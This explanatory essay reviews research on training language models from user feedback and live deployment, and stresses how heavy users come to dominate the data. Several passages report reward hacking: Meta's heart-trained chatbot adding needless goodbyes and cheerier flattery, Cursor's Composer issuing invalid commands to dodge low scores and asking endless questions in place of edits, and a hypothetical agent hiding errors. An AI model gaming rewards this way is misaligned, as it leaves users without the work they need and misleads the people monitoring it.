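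Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. It writes three paragraphs about choosing eggs and recommends twelve minutes. Ruth replies that twelve minutes gives a hard yolk, and that she only wants the number. She hasn't clicked a rating button, but her reply shows that the answer was wrong and too long.

Researchers usually have a second language model look for replies in which users react to an answer. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), this second model first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then scores the answer at 100, 80, 20 or 0. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort do not count as clear. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind such work, that people who correct a model are, on average, trying to get an answer they will like better.

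Estimates of how much feedback the logs contain vary widely. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4 found at least one sign in roughly 13% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted more than 90% of the follow-up messages as feedback. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task on these and 74 other conversations, found only 36% of the feedback.

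Feedback is most common late in long conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. Messages in which users tried a request again and included some feedback made up 27% of all user messages, but 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. Praise made up about 1%.

A method that learns only from replies favours people who write long conversations. Over one week, Tomas's single session of 300 messages provides up to 299 replies to learn from, and Ruth's two visits provide eight. Amina visits most often, 42 times, but provides none because she asks one question each time and leaves.

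### Turning complaints into better answers

Shi and colleagues use a complaint like Ruth's to produce a better answer. GPT-4 summarises what she wants (a correct time, given briefly), then writes a new answer with that summary in its instructions. The new answer, perhaps "Six minutes", becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. The main version of the dataset contains 20,281 such pairs.

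The models first imitate the preferred answers. They then go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × (gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer)),

where an answer's gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β again controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as "Six minutes" becomes more likely relative to the three paragraphs about eggs.

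The researchers trained three small models this way. For comparison, they also trained each model on UltraFeedback, a set of requests for which GPT-4 wrote two answers and picked the better one, with no user involved. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The win rates are adjusted for the judge model's bias toward long answers.

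| Model | Before training | Trained on user complaints | Trained on GPT-4's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

Most of the improvement also appears without any user feedback, so it probably comes from learning to write like GPT-4. The complaints made more difference on 540 held-out tasks, when the judge could see what the user wanted. On those tasks, the LLaMA 3 model trained on complaints beat the one trained on GPT-4's choices 50.8% of the time and lost 38.0% of the time.

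Those 540 tasks came from people who were not in the training data. To represent the majority, Shi and colleagues grouped similar requests and kept those whose preferences were closest to the rest of the group. This method finds the majority among examples rather than people, so a person who complains often can count more than once, and someone with unusual needs is unlikely to appear in the test. Shi and colleagues warn that the dataset may reflect a dissatisfied minority of users.

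Liu and colleagues asked whether the content of a complaint helps, or only knowing that an answer failed. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for 20,000 conversations at a time, either from scratch or after seeing the complaint, and trained two models to imitate those answers. MT-Bench has 80 short two-turn questions, scored out of 10. WildBench uses longer, harder requests from the same source as WildChat.

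| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

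The training set that used the complaint gave the best results on the short questions and the worst of the three on the hard ones. One explanation in the paper is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the person wants, and a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow stated ones less closely. Ruth's first message said nothing about length, so a model trained on her correction may learn to answer cooking questions with just a number, even for people who want to know why.

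Praise caused a different problem, because in LMSYS-Chat-1M users gave much of it when the model complied with attempts to get around its safety rules. Liu and colleagues also tried KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Training this way on praise and complaints from WildChat raised three of the four scores but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 24.3.

Automatic judges may also undervalue corrections. In the same paper, a reward model compared the two kinds of rewritten answer for LMSYS-Chat-1M. It preferred the answer that used the user's complaint only 19% of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% when it was. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested the value of corrections by planting errors in good answers, such as swapping a cause and its effect. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6%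 of the answers when given a correction and 86.3% without one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%.

The researchers also looked at cases where only the version written with the correction had removed the error. For Gemini's answers, a stronger judge model picked that version only 55% of the time. They found similar failures in real conversations, although their measure of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators there. Overlooking uncorrected errors could explain the reward model's choices, but it explains the WildBench losses less well, because there the trained models answered new questions and the judge had no earlier error to overlook.

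### Using only the complaints

A developer can also learn from complaints without a stronger model to write the good answers. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the twelve-minute answer as the rejected one. The model in training writes the preferred answer after seeing the whole conversation, including Ruth's complaint, and an instruction to improve. After each round, the updated model writes new preferred answers, while the rejected ones stay the same.

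The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights on WildFeedback's conversations. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of these conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Training began with 491 conversations in which a user had complained and then approved of a revised answer. For comparison, the researchers tested SPIN, an existing method that uses answers that satisfied users as the preferred ones. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are again adjusted for length.

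| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| The first 491 conversations | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1% | 45.8% |
| SPIN, two rounds, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0% | 30.9% |
| DRIFT, two rounds, about 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 57.6 | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| DRIFT, two rounds, about 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7% | 44.9% |

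DRIFT clearly beat SPIN, and its gains on WildBench came after the first stage. On AlpacaEval 2, however, when win rates are adjusted for length, training on the first 491 conversations produced nearly all of the smaller model's gain, and the larger model did slightly worse after the later rounds. Without that adjustment, both models' win rates rose by about nine points over the full training. A few dozen heavy users could dominate a set of 491 conversations.

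Some of the improvement may have little to do with what users disliked. The rejected answers came from ChatGPT and the preferred ones from Qwen, so training could also have taught Qwen to avoid the habits of older ChatGPT models. Either way, after the first stage, only users who complain influence DRIFT's training.

### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do not need a better answer at all. They take the original answer and calculate, for each word or piece of a word, how likely the model would have been to write it if it had already seen the user's reply:

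signal = log(probability with the reply / probability without it).

Suppose the model gave "twelve" a 40% probability when it first answered Ruth, but gives it 4% when her complaint is included in the context. The signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes "twelve" less likely. If "minutes" has a 90% probability both times, its signal is zero and training doesn't push its probability up or down. The opening words about choosing eggs would also get negative signals, because Ruth asked only for the number.

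The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which yielded about 50,000 replies. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every benchmark. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a set of hard technical questions from 14.0 to 15.5. When it was trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations instead, its win rate reached 50.7%, but its technical score fell to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about 1 on the technical questions.

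The method largely ignores replies unrelated to the answer. If Ruth had changed the subject to arithmetic, her message would barely have altered the probabilities. But the researchers warn that the method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the signals for a whole answer add up to

the user's own reward for the answer − a normalising term.

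Here "the user" is whoever sent the reply. Averaging over 50,000 replies is therefore a form of interaction weighting, in which a conversation with twenty replies supplies twenty examples.

A single user can also change a small model quickly. After Qwen3-4B had learned from 50 exchanges with one simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Patel's point that updating a model's weights takes far more examples than one person supplies may therefore hold for knowledge and skills, but not for style.

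### Corrections for everyone and preferences for some

Ruth's reply contains a correction that would help anyone (six minutes, not twelve) and a preference that many people don't share (to be given only the number). When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints and corrections, it classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to every future user who asks the same question.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) train separately on requirements that any good answer must meet and preferences that suit some situations. To tell them apart, a language model splits each reply into parts and compares the parts with the original request. In one set of real conversations, 19% of the parts were requirements, 43% were preferences, and 38% gave no reliable guidance. The researchers use the requirements to train an add-on that changes the model's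 default answers. They use the preferences to train a second add-on, which reads the request and the default answer and decides whether to suggest a change.

When the researchers trained a single add-on on both kinds, a 14-billion-weight Ministral model scored 64.6% instead of 66.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and 67.6% instead of 69.7% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions. The differences are small, but they support keeping the two kinds apart.

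Giving heavy users extra weight is easier to justify for corrections than for preferences. Li and colleagues did not look at how active users were, so it is still unknown whether heavy users send more of one than the other.

### Adding a description of the user

Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, add a persona of the user to each training example. A language model writes the persona from the user's past messages, listing up to five points, such as a liking for short answers. The model being trained can then learn to give short answers to users who like them, rather than to everyone. Among 5,000 WildChat users, the language model inferred that 36% wanted concise answers and 50% wanted expansive ones, so a single default would disappoint many people.

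Their first method is close to DRIFT's. The model rewrites a poor answer using the person's follow-up, and DPO trains the model on the original and the rewrite, with the persona in the prompt. Their second method needs no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them given the persona, and the best and worst form a pair. In principle, the model could learn from Amina's one-question visits this way.

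The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared its answers with ChatGPT's original answers. They used OpenAI's o3 model to predict, from each user's history, which answer that person would prefer.

| Training | Win rate without a persona | Win rate with a persona | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5% | 31.3% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 47.3% | 34.7% |
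| Rewrites using the follow-up | 52.0% | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 51.3% | 52.5% | 77.9% |

Information about the user raised the win rate by about 3 to 8 points when o3 judged on that user's behalf, and by less than 1 point on AlpacaEval 2, which isn't tailored to a particular user. Ten people who each judged 50 comparisons also preferred the trained models to the starting one nearly three quarters of the time. The models improved even without a persona in the prompt, so training had also changed their default answers. A user with no history would get defaults shaped by other people's conversations.

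Without filtering, rewrites based on follow-ups raised the win rate by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. One filter discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. This limits the damage from bad advice, but it also means that users mostly teach the model things the reward model already scores well. Another filter discarded pairs whose rejected answer was too short, so the model might learn nothing from a brief wrong answer.

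### Which people remain in the data

To write useful personas, Jin and colleagues needed users with a history of conversations, so they kept only those with at least three. They removed users with more than 100, who were often programs, and then users who gave no meaningful feedback. They also removed conversations longer than ten turns. If Amina, Tomas and Ruth had used the chatbot only for that one week, all three would be excluded, because Tomas and Ruth have too few conversations and Amina gives no feedback.

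The training data for rewrites came from 1,268 users, about 0.6% of the roughly 205,000 addresses in that version of WildChat. The 100 people in the test each had at least ten conversations, as did only about 1% of users in the larger, later version of WildChat. The experiment therefore leaves out the most extreme users and almost all of the light ones, and it measures success on heavy users, as judged by number of conversations. It doesn't show whether a person with one conversation would be better off.

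The same paper contains the most direct evidence on concentrated data. The researchers built two training sets of equal size, one from the 1,268 users and one from just ten people with many conversations each. The model trained on more people had the higher win rate, and its advantage grew with more data. Extra examples from the same person evidently helped less than examples from someone new. Ten people is an extreme case, and the test did not measure whether the model trained on their conversations had drifted towards their tastes.

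The other experiments mostly count conversations or replies. The table compares how each one treats users.

| Study | Training data | Limit per user | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 20,281 pairs | None in the main text | Benchmarks, and tasks from WildChat users absent from training |
| Liu and colleagues | 20,000 conversations per run | None in the main text | Benchmarks, one from the same source as WildChat |
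| Wang and colleagues | About 11,000 examples of dissatisfaction | None in the training algorithm | Benchmarks, one built from WildChat requests |
| Jin and colleagues | Conversations from 1,268 users | 100 conversations | Benchmarks, and 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | About 50,000 replies in 14,000 conversations | None in the main text | Benchmarks |

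Benchmarks cover more than the requests of logged users, but an average score over hundreds of questions would not show that a model had become better for frequent users and worse for everyone else. A researcher could check this fairly easily by training one model with every interaction weighted equally and another with every user weighted equally, then comparing their answers to requests from people who appear only once in the logs.

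### Coding and shopping agents

Feedback on agents is harder to use because one user reply may concern an hour of work. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained coding agents on sessions divided into spans, each covering the agent's work on one user request. Human annotators labeled each span positive, neutral or negative.

Removing the negative spans from training lowered the average score on three software-repair benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it from 41.8% to 44.4%. Even work that users disliked evidently contained useful examples of code, so a developer who deletes data to balance the influence of different users may also make the model less skilled.

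The best results came from a version of KTO that makes the model less likely to repeat the negative spans. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the agent solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training. On an internal benchmark, its score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. These tests mostly check whether the code works, so they would not show whether an agent had picked up one group's preferences about comments, file layout or how often to ask questions.

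Some agent data depends less on users' taste. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that learns from whatever follows an agent's action, including error messages, screen changes and the user's reply. Whether a command fails does not depend on who requested it, but frequent users still determine which commands the agent practises most. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines evidence from customers' purchases and their comments during the conversation. Learning from purchases improved the recommendations, and learning from comments improved the agent's response to shoppers' concerns. Using both would let a developer learn from customers who only buy or only comment.

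### What a saved log leaves out

Saved chats, like a recommender's logs, record reactions only to what users were shown. If a retrained model answers Ruth with "Six minutes", she might be satisfied, or she might ask whether the egg should come straight from the fridge. The experiments use a judge model to guess the missing reaction. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's before training, so some of the users' complaints may be about faults that the new answers do not have.

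Simulated replies are only a partial substitute for real ones. Li and colleagues compared two sets of training data and found feedback specific and clear enough to act on in 97% of the tasks with simulated users and 50% of those with real users.

Updating the model would also change who supplies the next round of data, because some people would need fewer messages and others would leave. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more written feedback once they know that models learn from it, and those with the strongest opinions may do so first. The researchers also expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but a saved log cannot show whether people the model serves badly would stay long enough to correct it.

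## Live experiments on deployed products

In a live experiment, a developer gives a newly trained model to real users and records what they do, which measures reactions that researchers working with saved chats have to guess. Meta, Cursor's makers and the chatbot company Chai have published live results, but none separated heavy users from light ones.

### Two early chatbots

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website where visitors could rate any of its messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues used the conversations and ratings to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

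About 31% of BlenderBot 3's users left a rating. The researchers classed users as hostile if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages in their conversations, and around 30% met that definition. Publicity affected who came. A small advertising trial before the launch attracted far less hostility than the site did after journalists and social media users wrote about it.

Users' ratings often differed from those of paid annotators. Annotators approved of 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. A reward model trained on about 94,000 user ratings predicted the annotators' judgments with 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on only 23,000 annotator ratings reached 88.8%. Combining the two kinds of rating raised accuracy to 89.2%.

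Before combining the ratings, the researchers removed all those from any user who disagreed too often with a model's predictions. This filter catches people who give false ratings on purpose, but it could also remove sincere users with unusual tastes. It might miss a group of prolific raters, because the model's predictions would partly reflect their ratings.

Annotators approved of 94.4% of the new model's answers after three rounds of training, compared with 85.3% of the old model's. On the live site, the share of messages that users gave a thumbs-up was 3.47% for the new model and 2.12% for the old one, and the share given a thumbs-down was 1.40% and 1.63%. The live figures come from only 957 conversations, and Xu and colleagues do not describe assigning users to the two models at random.

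Chai's app has millions of daily users, who talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, ask for a different answer or give a high star rating. They left the chatbot's weights unchanged. The chatbot wrote four answers to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

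In the simplest version of this method, an answer counts as engaging if the user replies to it. A conversation with 50 answers gives 49 engaging examples and one unengaging example, while a conversation with two answers gives one of each. People who have long conversations therefore provide most of the examples of an engaging answer.

The reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a separate 30-day test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three of the models with the same chatbot without one.

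| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would continue a conversation produced the largest increase in conversation length but the smallest improvement in retention. Average conversation length gives more weight to people who start many conversations, while retention counts each new user once. The two metrics also measure different things, since someone can talk for an hour and not want to come back.

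*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among heavy users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations had fewer conversations, and the 10% with the most conversations had shorter ones. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a developer who rewards long conversations may be learning from people who do not visit often.

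Chai's star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars 84% of the time, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A model that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, presumably because it helped the app avoid bad answers.

### Meta's test of heart reactions

Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as their signal after checking how well different kinds of feedback predicted retention on Meta's chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings. The researchers adjusted for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but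 people who already liked the chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Answers with hearts made up 10% of these examples, about 100 times their share in the product, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. This oversampling also makes people who leave many hearts far more prominent in the training data than in ordinary use. Han and colleagues do not mention any limit on how many examples one person could contribute.

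About 85% of the time, the reward model scored a message that had received a heart higher than one that had not. It was poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

To test whether it could predict live results, Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured in live tests. They suggest using such scores, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. However, Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, and the score may predict hearts less reliably for a model trained to raise it.

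For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They combined the heart reward with helpfulness and safety rewards based on annotators' judgements, and varied only the weight on the heart reward.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
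| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Change in live heart rate | None | +9.7% | +28% |
| Live messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The live test confirmed that training on hearts produced more hearts, but helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. The researchers measured helpfulness only with a reward model, not with live users. The aggressive version scored 16% lower than the baseline, but that percentage is hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

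The safety results may reflect how people react to refusals. Users rarely leave a heart when the chatbot declines a request, even when declining is right, so the heart reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

### Why users left more hearts

The retrained models wrote more cheerfully, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their answers stayed about the same length. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every message, especially when a user's message was unclear.

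The goodbyes alone explain little of the increase, and the warmer tone probably explains more. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2 more messages per hundred than the baseline. If each of those was twice as likely to receive a heart, the overall heart rate would rise by about 2%, not 28%.

Shorter conversations could also have raised the figure, because Meta measured hearts per message. Suppose users leave one heart for every 100 conversations, and each conversation contains ten messages from the chatbot. The rate is then 0.1%. If early goodbyes cut conversations to eight messages, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% increase, even though the number of hearts per conversation has not changed. Han and colleagues do not report conversation length or retention for the test, so readers cannot tell how much shorter conversations affected the figure.

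Among the chatbot's ten most common uses, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where hearts were already most common. On ChatGPT, a small group of heavy voice users accounts for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. If the same is true of Meta's chatbot, a small group could have shaped the model's tone for everyone, including people who use it only for practical questions. Han and colleagues did not compare users by activity, so this is an inference.

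They found that the simplest way to limit reward hacking was to try several weights on hearts and avoid the highest. They also proposed rewarding hearts only for answers with a high helpfulness score. Under that rule, a warm goodbye would still earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to an unclear question.

### When one person's prompts count as separate evidence

Meta randomised users, but Han and colleagues' statistical test treated every prompt as an independent observation. Suppose someone who often leaves hearts sends 300 prompts during the experiment and happens to get the aggressive version. That version's rate of hearts rises for reasons unrelated to its training, and treating the 300 prompts as independent evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

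Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If every user sends m prompts, the total number of hearts from one user has a variance of

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r],

where σ² is the variance of the result for one prompt, and r is the correlation between two prompts from the same user. The part in square brackets is the design effect. If r is zero, it equals 1 and the ordinary test is correct. Otherwise, the true standard error is larger than the ordinary one by the square root of the design effect.

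A result is usually called statistically significant if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. From Han and colleagues' figures, the 9.7% increase is 2.12 standard errors and the 28% increase is 5.87. The increases therefore stop being significant if the design effect exceeds

(2.12 / 1.96)² ≈ 1.17 for the 9.7% increase

(5.87 / 1.96)² ≈ 9.0 for the 28% increase.

If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of only 0.02 would make the smaller increase insignificant. The larger increase would remain significant unless the correlation were almost 0.9.

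Han and colleagues do not publish the correlation, r, which depends on how concentrated the hearts are among users. Suppose 10% of users leave a heart on 1% of the answers they receive, and the rest never leave any. The overall rate is 0.1%, as in Meta's data, and r is about 0.009. If instead 1% of users leave a heart on 10% of their answers, the overall rate is the same but r is about 0.1.

Heavy users increase the design effect further. When people send different numbers of prompts, m in the formula becomes

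(sum of each user's prompts squared) / (total prompts).

If 1,000 people send ten prompts each, the formula gives 10. If 900 of them send five each and the other 100 send 55 each, the average is still ten prompts per person, but the formula gives 32.5.

| Who leaves the hearts | Design effect if everyone sends ten prompts | Design effect with 100 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of users, on 1% of answers | 1.08 | 1.28 |
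| 1% of users, on 10% of answers | 1.89 | 4.12 |

The 28% increase is significant in all four of these invented cases, but the 9.7% increase in only one. Even the 28% increase would not be significant if hearts came from 1% of users and m in the formula were 100. Both increases could remain significant with somewhat larger design effects if Meta recorded more than the million prompts per version that the researchers used in their calculation.

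Meta could settle the question from its own records by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of prompts. This would correct the margin of error but leave heavy users' extra weight in the average. To find out whether the typical person left more hearts, Meta would also need to weight each user equally.

### Cursor's training on accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor began training the model on these decisions in 2025. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

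0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and whether further suggestions might follow elsewhere in the code.

Cursor could release a version and collect data for the next step within two hours. The final model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and programmers would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from withholding suggestions that programmers did not want.

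GitHub Copilot had reduced unwanted suggestions without changing the model. According to Cursor's post, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot used a separate filter with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the filter's score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. A filter like this can show fewer suggestions to someone who keeps rejecting them, while Cursor's training changes the model that all users share.

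Cursor's Tab model runs every time someone types a character or moves their cursor, which happens more than 400 million times a day. Full-time programmers therefore have extra weight in its training. If they mostly use popular languages, the model could learn not to make suggestions in rarer ones, and Cursor would then get little feedback that might correct this. A few suggestions would still appear because the training method includes some random variation. Cursor did not report results by programming language or user activity.

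RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training. Before releasing a new model, the developer runs an A/B test to check whether users accept more of its suggestions.

### Composer and its reward hacks

Composer does more on its own, such as editing several files and running commands, so Cursor needs other signals to judge it. In their later post about Composer, Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of version 1.5 in Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. After live training, the measure of edits remaining in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%.

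These changes are modest. If they are relative to the old rates, an edit survival rate of 70% would rise to about 71.6%. Edits from one person's project are likely to succeed or fail together, which would make the results less certain. Readers cannot check for this design effect because the post gives no number of users or margin of error.

Shorter waits may also explain part of the improvement. When Irvine and colleagues slowed Chai's chatbot by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Cursor's users may have complained less because Composer answered faster, even if the code it wrote was no better.

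The test would also miss programmers who always choose a model themselves instead of using Auto, and they may have stronger opinions about how a coding agent should behave. Because the training cycle is five hours long, each batch comes mostly from whoever is working at that time. A batch from the European morning would contain few programmers from California.

During live training, Composer also learned to earn rewards in ways its engineers had not intended. It learned to issue invalid commands to avoid bad scores, and to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written.

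Cursor does not publish this reward, but invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user deletes it, while a question earns 0. If Composer has a 40% chance of success, editing earns an average of

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2,

so asking a question is better. One question may be useful when a request is unclear. But if the next question also earns 0, Composer can keep asking and never attempt the difficult edit.

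Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline. The simplified Tab reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but this works as intended for Tab because a programmer can keep typing when no suggestion appears. If an agent does nothing when asked to repair a program, the user still needs the repair.

### Whether users reveal reward hacking

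Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw in the reward just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and will react badly if the model does not help them, so engineers can treat each exploit as a bug report and use it to improve the reward.

Live experiments work when the damage is obvious, because users can only react to problems they notice. A programmer whose agent asks five questions and changes nothing will probably complain or give up. But suppose an agent can either fix an error properly or hide the error message. If programmers complain about 10% of the proper fixes, because they take longer, and only about 4% of the hidden errors, because few people discover them, training on complaints will favour hiding errors.

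Meta's test is a direct counterexample. The version with the most visible reward hacking also received the most hearts from live users. Some users may have disliked its unnecessary goodbyes, but a reward based on hearts could not capture that.

Cursor also gives much of the credit to its engineers, who discovered the drop in edits by monitoring Composer's behaviour rather than waiting for complaints. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes similar monitoring during simulated training. Engineers noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to do everything through the terminal, and added rewards to discourage such behaviours. Developers can therefore catch some exploits without users if they monitor the model's behaviour as well as its score.

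Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether the reward captures what users want, and which users it reflects. A professional may discover within a day that an agent has stored passwords unsafely, while a beginner may never find out. The model would then learn from the beginner's surviving code that the unsafe method works. Giving more weight to heavy users could improve the model here, if they are also more expert.

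That reasoning does not apply to matters of taste, such as how often to ask before editing. Complaints could fall overall while rising among beginners, and Cursor's published results would not show it.

Jackson and colleagues present a related effect as an advantage, because live training on specific populations suits the specialised versions of Composer that Cursor is exploring. But a shared model will also adapt to whoever supplies most of the data, even if nobody intended it to.

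### From Cursor to Grok

Cursor has since expanded other kinds of training. It says Composer 2.5 learned from 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, engineers remove a feature from a real codebase and the agent has to rebuild it. The engineers also used written feedback to adjust individual steps in the agent's work, including its coding style and communication. More synthetic tasks could reduce live users' influence on the final model, though the number of tasks alone does not show how much each source contributed.

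Data from Cursor's users now also helps train a model intended for other kinds of work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released Grok 4.5 after training it with Cursor. Cursor describes the model as its first for more than software engineering, including finance and legal work. The training data included trillions of tokens from real interactions between programmers and agents.

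Those interactions could affect the model even if nobody used the programmers' reactions as rewards. A model that learns from many coding sessions may pick up habits such as running a test after each change or giving brief technical explanations. Some habits would help an accountant check a spreadsheet, but others might make the answers harder to follow. Cursor's most active programmers could therefore influence answers for people who have never used Cursor, though no published test has measured this.

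SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced. The two companies' teams also trained Grok 4.7 together, using a longer training run on harder tasks that take several hours. On November 30, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had become Grok Build but kept the software that runs its agent. Neither SpaceXAI nor GitHub appears to have published live training results comparable to those for Composer 1.5.

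## Experiments with simulated users and hostile raters

Simulating users makes it easier to find out how small a group can shape a model, because researchers choose the users and decide what each one wants. A company that tests a model on its own customers does not choose them or know what each of them wants. Other researchers have studied raters who deliberately give false feedback.

A few users can gain a large influence through volume, susceptibility or intent.

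| Route | Example | Does it depend on heavy use? |
|---|---|---|
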